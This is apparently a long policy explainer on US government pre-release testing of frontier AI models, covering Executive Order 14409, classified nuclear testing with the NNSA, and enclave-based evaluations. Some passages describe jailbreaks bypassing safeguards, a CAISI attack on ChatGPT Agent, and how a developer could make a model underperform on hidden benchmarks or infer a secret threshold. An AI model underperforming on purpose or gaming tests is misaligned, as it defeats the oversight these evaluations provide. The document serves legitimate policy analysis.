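A count also doesn't show what the evaluations led to, since 40 evaluations could have led to 40 repairs or to none. To judge each evaluation, an outsider would need to know which version of the model CAISI received, how long it had, how hard the testers tried, what they found and what the developer then did. This information has become harder to get since CAISI stopped publishing its research, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026.

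## What does the June 2026 executive order ask developers to do before release?

Executive Order 14409 invites developers of models that are unusually good at hacking to take three voluntary steps before release: ask the government whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, give agencies access to it for up to 30 days before other outside partners receive it, and choose those partners together with the government. The detailed terms are in an unpublished seven-page framework, which the White House says it completed by the 1 August 2026 deadline.

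### Why the order concentrates on hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and made it available only to a restricted group. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, traces the executive order to that announcement.

Section 3 of the order gives defenders a head start by staging the release of such a model. The government gets it first, then selected organisations, and then the public. If everyone got it on the same day, a criminal could start looking for weaknesses in a hospital's software as soon as the hospital could.

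The Congressional Research Service compares this treatment of AI with that of sensors and lasers, which have both civilian and military uses and fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. The comparison fits the order's reasoning better than its mechanism, because exporters of such goods often need a licence, while section 3 does not create a licence requirement. The Brennan Center saw the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's opposition to regulation with its recognition that it could not ignore the security risks.

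### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, directs agencies, not developers. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) had 60 days to set up a testing process and to design a voluntary framework with developers. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST.

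The tests are a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not specify whether agencies test a model with its safeguards on or off. Since it refers only to capabilities, agencies would probably want the safeguards reduced or removed, as CAISI often does. In that case, a developer could not avoid coverage by training a powerful model to refuse.

A model that scores above a certain threshold is a covered frontier model. The order does not give the threshold, which is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Executive Order 14110 set a limit of 10²⁶ operations, so a company could tell from its own training records whether it had to report. A threshold based on capability is better targeted, because it can include a small model that hacks well and exclude a huge one that doesn't. But a developer without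 access to the tests has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

The order is not entirely clear about who decides whether a particular model meets the threshold. Directly after a sentence about determining the threshold, it states, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Read strictly, this might only give the director the job of setting the threshold, not applying it. The Federation of American Scientists takes the sentence to cover both, which is the likelier meaning, since the order gives no other official the job of applying the threshold. The director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement.

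Once a model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer than these partners, but news reports often shorten the provision to 30 days before release. For instance, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described it as a period before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offers agencies a single week is still within the terms.

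The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal or leak the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirements on use could matter most to a developer because they might, for example, stop an agency that is supposed to be testing the model from using it in its own hacking operations. The order leaves the content of the requirements to the framework.

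The order also gives little detail about what agencies should do during the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service expects them to probe the model for offensive and defensive uses. Section 3 does not require the agencies to report what they find about a particular weakness, or the developer to fix anything.

In the last step, developers would "collaborate with the Federal Government" to choose the trusted partners, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria, maximum number, or rule for settling disagreements between the two sides. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of partners. CISA helps operators such as rural hospitals get cyber defence tools, which can include covered frontier models, so some of these operators might become partners.

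Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, an online journal of security law, the administration would have needed an existing or new statute to create such a requirement lawfully, and courts would have blocked an attempt without one. The president therefore probably gave up no actual power by including the clause. The clause also applies only to section 3, so agencies keep their powers under other laws, which the Commerce Department used to suspend Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ten days after the order.

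Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if agencies kept a model for 45 days or wrongly classed it as covered. To sue, the developer would have to rely on a signed agreement or another law.

### One model's route to release

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, is training a model that it expects to be good at finding software flaws, and decides to follow the whole procedure. All the dates and durations below are also invented, except the 30-day limit.

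| Date in 2027 | What happens | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Larkfield asks whether its unfinished model is covered | None |
| 1 to 22 February | Agencies run the classified benchmarks, and the NSA director decides that the model is covered | None |
| 22 February to 1 March | Larkfield and the agencies agree on security terms and set up access | None |
| 1 to 31 March | Agencies examine the model while Larkfield and the government choose partners | 30 days at most for access; none for choosing partners |
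| 31 March to 28 April | Trusted partners use the model to find and patch flaws | None |
| 28 April | Larkfield releases the model to the public | None |

The route takes 86 days, and the order limits only 30 of them. That limit applies to access to models that are already covered, so it doesn't include the benchmarking in February. Agencies presumably need some earlier access to run the benchmarks, which the order doesn't limit.

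Larkfield can save time by asking early, since the order allows requests about models "under development". But the agencies would then test an unfinished model, and a version that scores just below the threshold in February might score above it after another month of training. The order does not say whether Larkfield would have to ask again.

The procedure could also be much shorter. If the NSA director decided on 22 February that the model was not covered, Larkfield could release it as soon as it was ready. But the order sets aside no time for repairs, so if agencies found a serious problem on 30 March, Larkfield would have to either give partners the model the next day as planned or postpone.

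The partner stage for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, less than half the time Larkfield allowed. OpenAI opened the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026 at the government's request, according to a company statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, and Forlini dates the public release to 9 July. The framework was still unfinished, so this case does not show what the final terms provide.

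### Is 30 days a long time?

The order's May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry reportedly wanted 14. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the reduction to 30 days probably a good change, especially for a voluntary scheme, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

How much a wait hurts a developer depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading model stays ahead for seven weeks. A 14-day wait would take up less than a third of that lead, a 30-day wait would take up about 60%, and a 90-day wait would last nearly twice as long as the lead. Larkfield's 86-day wait would also outlast the lead, even though the government's own period is only 30 days.

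A model would not necessarily lose 60% of its time in the lead, because a developer loses its position only if a rival releases something better during the delay. If all the leading companies wait equally long, their models come out later but in the same order. A company is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't wait, either because they are abroad or because they have declined to take part. Many models also earn money without ever being the best available.

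The Congressional Research Service warns that the government's 30 days may not be long enough to identify potential risks. Defenders also need time after the testing to write and install patches. The partner stage may matter more to them than the government's 30 days, but the order does not guarantee that it will last even a day.

### What NSPM-11 adds

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced Biden's NSM-25. NSPM-11 mainly concerns the government's own use of AI and the protection of companies' AI from theft and attack, and it adds no further step before release.

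According to the Congressional Research Service, NSPM-11 supports the order by directing four officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies. They are the secretaries of defence and energy, the director of national intelligence, and the director of the NSA, who acts through the agency's AI Security Center. The work could include information sharing, joint testing and research, and technical support.

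A developer such as Larkfield could therefore deal with the NSA for several reasons at once. The agency might measure how well Larkfield's model can hack and advise the company on protecting the model's parameters from theft. It might also be negotiating to buy the model for its own staff, which NSPM-11 encourages.

A practical reason to combine these roles is that an agency that tests a model is well placed to help protect it. A powerful model is especially attractive to thieves before release, and each agency with access is another place it could leak from. However, a company that hopes for a contract or relies on the NSA's advice may find it harder to refuse the agency early access.

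### A framework that only participants can read

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with industry at staff-level meetings. Forlini's unnamed sources said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended.

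The companies seem to have had little time with the final version. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported, also from unnamed sources, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the meeting. This is consistent with the earlier comments if three of them had seen only a draft.

Three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). By early December, there appeared to be no public version of the framework and no public list of participants.

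It is unclear whether the order's framework covers open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The order does not distinguish them from models that a company keeps on its own servers, but *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as applying to models whose developers don't release their code. Axios' sources said only that the August meetings had discussed open-source models. A developer cannot recall an open model once others have downloaded its parameters, so testing before release is the last chance to hold it back.

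Allen's organisation, the non-profit Protect Democracy, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

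The refusal included an index of the records, which is the best public evidence about the framework so far. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report from a small news site, summarises it:

- One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- Another is a draft executive order on AI security from 24 May, which the government cites as its record on the framework's legal authority.
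- The other 28 are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

The 28 messages are strong evidence that the government has used the partner procedure, and that it started doing so more than a month before the framework was finished. The earliest message is from the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, so it may well concern that model, although the index doesn't include the names of models or companies. The later messages suggest that the government kept using the procedure after the framework was in place. The messages support Semafor's report that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

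The index also suggests how developers and the government choose partners. The government says the names come from "confidential customer lists" that it received for national security purposes. Most likely, a developer proposes some of its own customers and officials approve or reject them.

Who else takes part is unknown. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say in late August which companies had joined the programme. The commitments in the September White House accord do not identify them either. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in early December that six companies had agreed on dates for internal controls and outside auditors, but those dates are part of the accord, not the framework.

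### Should the order cover more than hacking?

A model could give expert help with a biological weapon and still not be covered, because the benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities. Its developer would then have no reason under the order to offer the government early access.

One reply is that early access is unusually valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the model to find a software flaw and patch it within weeks, whereas nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 30 days. A weaker reply is that CAISI already tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. Those agreements cover only five companies, and their published descriptions contain no threshold for giving a model special treatment.

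That justifies starting with hacking more than it justifies testing only for hacking, because early testing also gives the developer a chance to strengthen its safeguards, which are as useful against biological misuse as against hacking. The Congressional Research Service adds that even cyber testing could have gaps if the criteria are too narrow or major developers decline to take part.

### Should the NSA set the threshold and apply it?

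The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Too high a threshold would let dangerous models through without early access, and too low a threshold would delay harmless ones.

The NSA has a reason to set the threshold for coverage low. According to DiMolfetta, it wants access to "all" AI models, and under the order, a finding that a model is covered leads to the 30 days of access.

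In the arrangement's defence, few other bodies can match the NSA's expertise in offensive hacking, and a single decision-maker is likely to be quicker than a committee. The director also has to consult officials outside the agency, and a developer that thinks the threshold is unreasonable can refuse access, at least in principle.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors to assess the evaluation standards. These would be federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit bodies that work for government agencies under long-term agreements. The Federation suggests MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Government officials with security clearance would still make the final determination. The proposal is modelled on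 FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before an agency decides whether to use it.

These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department. Those contracts also weaken the proposal, because the centres would not be independent of the department that includes the NSA. They would probably be good at finding a badly designed test, but less likely to tell the NSA that it was claiming access to too many models. The extra work would also lengthen the wait for a determination, which already has no time limit.

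### Who deserves early access?

Early access benefits the partners themselves. A bank that gets a new model a month before its competitors can secure its systems sooner and may also learn to use the model in its business. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race.

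The Center for American Progress worries about political favouritism. In its hypothetical example, the administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denies it to the Democratic National Committee. The order contains no criteria that would rule this out, apart from its general aims of secure innovation and stronger infrastructure.

Developers' role in the choice offers some protection against favouritism, because if names come from their customer lists, officials are not choosing from the whole economy. But an organisation that is not yet a customer may have no way onto the list. That could favour a large bank, which probably already pays for a leading model, over a small water utility, which probably doesn't but may need the help more.

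It was also unclear in August whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, according to Axios, and Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI also tests American models before release. If it counts as a trusted partner, a developer that follows the order might have to wait until the US government has had its 30 days before giving UK AISI access.

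The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what a partner does. For example, any organisation might qualify if it runs part of the power grid and has staff able to act on the flaws it finds. A rejected applicant could then at least see which condition it had failed to meet.

### How much has to stay secret?

In its refusal letter, the government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also claims protection for confidential business information, presidential communications and legal advice, and invokes a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

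Secrecy is easiest to justify for the benchmarks. A developer that knew the questions could make its model underperform on them to stay below the threshold. A foreign government could learn from the questions which hacking abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and perhaps which defences it considers weak. Withholding the partners' names is also defensible, because a list of everyone with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone trying to steal the model.

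These arguments apply much less to the framework's ordinary terms, such as how a developer asks for a determination, how long an answer should take and what agencies may do with a model. The order does not require the framework to be secret. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) described it as unclassified, and a White House official defended keeping it private, telling Axios that the government does not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. By October the government was withholding it under an exemption that covers only classified information. Officials may have classified the document since then, but the published account of the index does not explain the change.

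Keeping these terms private also undermines the order's aim of attracting volunteers. Semafor pointed out that companies that were not briefed could face a complicated choice about joining a scheme they had not seen. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the partners or the reasoning behind any result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision not to publish "baffling".

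The government could answer much of this criticism by publishing the procedure and the criteria for partners while keeping the tests, the threshold and the partners' names secret. In its letter, it refused to release even part of the 60 pages, saying it could not reasonably separate any of the text from what it had to protect.

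## How can a company test for dangers whose details are classified?

A company has four main options. Government staff with security clearances can test the model, the company's own cleared staff can test it in secure facilities, the government can supply hints that it has made safe to share, or the company can test on harmless substitutes. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) used more than one of these options to build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons.

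The difficulty is checking the model's answers. If a model describes how to build part of a weapon, someone has to know whether the description is right, because a confident wrong answer is of little use to an attacker. Most people with that knowledge work under secrecy rules, and even confirming a correct answer to an uncleared engineer would give the secret away.

### Information that starts out secret

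Nuclear weapons information can be classified before any official has reviewed it, whereas most other classified information becomes secret because an official decides that it should be and marks it. The Energy Department's rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, define "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or moved to another category. The rules apply to anyone who generates information that might fit this definition, and they presume that new information of this kind is classified until the department's director of classification decides otherwise.

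Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that writes out instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. Their main precedent is a 1979 case in which a judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its writer had assembled from interviews and public material. They also suggest that an open model's parameters might be born secret if anyone could retrieve nuclear secrets from them.

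This legal argument is not settled law, and the department's own rules complicate it. When private people generate information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that it is Restricted Data, and must do so in writing. Under *§ 1045.90* of the Code of Federal Regulations, as it stood in May 2025, the department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register but need not reveal any details. Officials seem to have rarely used this power. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, identified at least two cases, both about enriching uranium with lasers.

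A company that tests in good faith probably faces little risk of prosecution, because the criminal penalties require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. But Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in 1979 more or less inferred the "reason to believe" from the danger of the material. They think a developer's own published warnings about nuclear risk could count against it in the same way, which would put the companies that are most open about the problem at the greatest legal risk.

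The rules affect a company's testing in several places:

- **Staff.** Uncleared employees cannot see a classified answer key. A company can hold a permit for access to Restricted Data, but this brings duties of its own. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. § 1016.19*, a permit holder that produces something doubtful, and finds no clear answer in the department's guide, must mark it "Confidential, Restricted Data" and ask the department.
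- **Test questions.** A classified question cannot go to an ordinary company server. In March 2026 ISOO (2026), the office in the National Archives that oversees the handling of classified information, told agencies that their staff may not enter such information into an AI system that is connected to the internet or to any environment not accredited for it. The ban also covers "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. A company's promise to keep no logs would not lift it.
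- **Stored outputs.** A long round of nuclear red-teaming leaves thousands of replies in logs, backups and graders' spreadsheets. If one of them happens to be accurate, the company may hold Restricted Data on a system that nobody has approved for it, and have no employee who could recognise it. Deleting everything would destroy the evidence needed to check a repair, while keeping everything would build up a collection worth stealing.

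Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process for engaging with its evaluations. They argue that informal conversations with officials may work for a handful of large developers, but smaller developers will reach the same capabilities later and need to know whom to ask.

### Four ways round the problem

Government staff with security clearances can ask the model about the classified details and recognise a correct answer. This testing has to run on a classified system, so the company must supply a copy of each version it wants tested. The testers can then share only what they are permitted to disclose. If they report that the model "knows too much about one stage of the process" but can't say which stage, the company will struggle to act on the finding.

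Company staff with security clearances know how to get the best performance out of their own model, a skill that government physicists may lack. But clearances take time to get and are generally open only to US citizens, so few employees may qualify. The larger problem is that a cleared employee might know exactly why a safeguard fails but not be allowed to explain it to the colleagues who maintain it.

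To produce unclassified indicators, the government writes down the signs of a dangerous conversation at a level of detail that it can share. Engineers can build these indicators into software and keep using them after the government's experts have left. The indicators lose some precision this way, and the company cannot tell what the government left out. An indicator might describe the general subject around a secret without naming the secret, so a filter built on it would flag harmless conversations about that subject, or miss a dangerous one that approached the secret through a different subject.

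A company can test a model on harmless substitutes as often as it likes without anyone's permission. For example, it might use unclassified physics problems that require skills similar to those the classified task requires, much as the DualChem questions do for chemistry. But the results may not carry over to the real task. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised choosing substitutes at least as easy as the real task, so that a model's failure on the substitute suggests it would fail the real task too. Only someone who knows the classified task can judge whether a substitute is as easy, so the company still needs a cleared expert to check its choice at least once.

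### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a nuclear classifier

The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). By November it was testing the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run through February 2025. The tests took place in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, on servers the Energy Department already had, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. Anthropic told Axios it believed nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before.

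Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that, after a year of this work, it and the NNSA began to build a safeguard. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to compile a list of "nuclear risk indicators" meant to distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic's staff, who then turned the list into a classifier.

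To test the classifier, Anthropic and the NNSA needed conversations whose correct labels they already knew. The NNSA had to keep some of its information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they used artificial conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more (over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran the conversations through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

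Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that the classifier mislabelled the remaining 5.2% of harmful prompts as benign.

The three percentages imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful and 27% benign, since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the total. In a set of 300, that is roughly 80 benign prompts, which is not many for judging false alarms. Anthropic also does not say whether the final figures come from fresh prompts or from ones already used to guide the refinements. If the prompts were reused, the figures would overstate the classifier's performance.

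Anthropic called the results preliminary and ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because those prompts were not written for the classifier, although professional testers may not write like someone seeking a nuclear weapon. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic. The detection rate would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

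Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool.

The partnership's future became uncertain in early 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude. An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). By early December, no outcome of the review appeared to be public. Anthropic can presumably keep the classifier running without the NNSA, but it would need the agency, or someone with similar knowledge, to update the indicators or check a new version against classified information.

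### Why rare dangers produce so many false alarms

Dangerous nuclear conversations are rare, and this makes even an accurate classifier hard to use. Take an invented case in which one conversation in 1,000,000 is dangerous. The classifier detects 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Over 100 million conversations, the results would be roughly these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
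|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100,000 | 99,899,900 | 99,999,900 |

Only 95 of some 100,000 alarms are real, or about 1 in 1,000. Catching more of the dangerous conversations would hardly help, since a classifier that caught all 100 would still raise the same 100,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in a million.

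If a classifier flags none of *n* harmless prompts, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* prompts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*.

A test with around 80 harmless prompts, like Anthropic's, can show at best that the false-alarm rate is below about 4%, though the true rate may well be far lower. To show a rate below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, and for one in a million it would need about 3 million. The prompts would also have to resemble real traffic. Anthropic described its synthetic examples as clear cases and found real conversations more complex, so even the 4% limit may not hold for actual users.

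A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another tool in the invented case kept 95% of the real alarms and cleared 99% of the false ones, about 90 real alarms would remain among 1,000 false ones, or 1 in 12. Human reviewers could cope with that. The improvement depends on the two tools making different mistakes. If both flag a news story because it contains the words "enriched uranium", the second tool adds little.

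The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. Having another tool check again takes almost no effort, so a company can tolerate many false alarms if that is the only response. Suspending accounts or reporting users to the authorities after the first alarm alone would harm around 1,000 innocent people for each dangerous one. Human review poses a problem specific to this subject, because a reviewer without a clearance might read an accurate answer that the government regards as Restricted Data.

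### Hiding the test from the developer

Even unclassified test questions are often worth hiding from the company whose model they test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer that knows the questions could raise or lower the model's score, or train the model to behave safely only on those tasks.

The simplest solution is for a third party to hold both the questions and the model. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme of this kind called AI Technology Evaluation. Outside organisations contribute private datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in an environment that keeps the data away from the developers. NIST then publishes each model's scores by name, with a measure of uncertainty, so developers can see how their models compare with others.

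This protects the questions better than it protects the model, because the developer has to hand the model over. The work is also still far from weapons testing. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists the first three tasks, which involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the programme started with results from a single model. NIST eventually wants the programme to be secure enough for controlled unclassified data, but that would still exclude classified material. A NIST division other than CAISI runs the programme.

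CAISI and OpenMined are researching evaluations that keep both sides' secrets. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) gives national security as one possible reason for the secrecy, but its examples of what CAISI might measure are effects on workers and productivity, so weapons tests may not come first.

OpenMined's software has already run such a test, although CAISI was not among the participants. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe an evaluation of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. The procedure works like this:

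1. One party starts the enclave. The chip issues a signed fingerprint of the software that is running, and both parties check it.
2. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
3. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, but the hidden parts may only use functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
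4. The enclave runs the test once both have approved, and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on.

The evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit that works on verifying AI systems. It used prompts that no model had processed before, some about chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, and its staff decrypted and judged the replies. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the replies, and AVERI never saw the model's parameters. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the only earlier attempt with UK AISI and Anthropic, in 2024, which used an open model as a stand-in, so neither side had a real secret at stake.

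Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection in the Gemini test was incomplete. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint, so AVERI had to partly trust the company whose model it was testing. The test used a small model on a single chip, whereas the largest models would need a cluster of protected machines. The computing overhead was slight, and legal agreements and code review took most of the effort.

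An enclave could let the NNSA use secret questions without holding a usable copy of the model, which might persuade a developer that is reluctant to let its parameters leave its own servers. But ISOO's ban applies to any environment that isn't accredited, however well encrypted, so an agency would need to run the enclave inside an approved system. The people who read the replies would still need clearances.

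### What a bare verdict reveals

In the most secretive arrangement, the developer learns only whether its model scored above or below a hidden threshold. The classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 could work this way.

A verdict of "above" or "below" a limit is enough to decide which procedure applies to a model, but it gives the developer little help in making the model safer. For example, a model might score 95 on a secret test with a secret limit of 60. If the developer retrains the model to remove dangerous knowledge and the score falls to 65, the verdict is still "above", so the developer might abandon a method that was working. The developer also cannot tell which tasks the model did well on, or whether the score was so close to the limit that a repeat test could have reversed the verdict. A verdict of "below" may mean that the model is weak, or that the testers failed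 to get its best performance out of it.

A developer can learn more from a series of one-word verdicts than from any single one. If it also runs its own unclassified test on the same models, and finds that those scoring 40 and 55 came out "below" while one scoring 70 came out "above", it can infer that the limit lies between 55 and 70 on its own scale, provided the two tests rank models alike. Each new verdict narrows the range. A developer allowed unlimited attempts could keep adjusting a model until it fell just under the limit, perhaps without making it much safer. The government therefore has a reason to restrict the number of attempts, even though an honest developer would want many attempts to check its fixes.

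Officials could instead add a short unclassified explanation to the verdict, naming the general area where the model did too well. The developer would then know where to look, much as Anthropic did once it had the NNSA's indicators, and the test questions could stay secret.

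## What has testing with government found, and what did companies change?

Government testers have bypassed the safeguards of several leading models, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they fixed much of what the testers found. Most of the evidence for these fixes comes from the companies. Tests of what models can do have mostly shown how a new model compares with older ones, and published accounts rarely connect the results to product changes.

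### The joint tests of late 2024

In late 2024, CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute, or US AISI) and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both models are long out of date, but the institutes wrote up these tests themselves, whereas many later results have reached the public through the companies.

*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, by US AISI and UK AISI, covers hacking, biology, software development and safeguards. US AISI gave the model 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 13, and the best of three comparison models solved 14. UK AISI used 47 challenges, most of them private. The model solved 36% of those at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, against 29% for the best comparison model. In biology, US AISI found that the model did about as well as the other models on multiple-choice research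 questions, and usually much worse than human experts. With access to bioinformatics software, it sometimes beat the experts. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

Known jailbreaks defeated the safeguards in most of CAISI's tests, and UK AISI could routinely get past the safeguards in the version it tested. A program graded the replies, and an appendix to the longer technical report (US AISI, 2024) describes how CAISI developed that program. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release on 22 October 2024, but their summary doesn't mention any fixes.

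US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the second test, which did not cover safeguards. Experts from the NSA and CISA helped US AISI with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with biology. o1 solved 18 of US AISI's 40 hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 14. On UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%. The version of o1 the institutes received had trouble using software tools. The testers worked around this, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

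UK AISI's figures also suggest how much a score can depend on the set-up. In the first test, none of the four models scored above 36% on the apprentice-level tasks. The second test compared the same four models with o1 on a set of challenges with the same description, and one of the four scored 46%. The rise could be due to better software around the models or to chance. The institutes called both sets of findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

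### The repairs of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. These accounts contain the most specific public evidence that government testing changed a product.

The clearest case in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) is ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

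OpenAI does not give the number of attempts, so "about half" could mean five out of ten or 500 out of 1,000. The exact rate matters little, since even a 10% success rate would have justified a repair. It matters more that the product was already public, because this means the flaws had survived OpenAI's own checks. That is good evidence that CAISI found something the company had missed.

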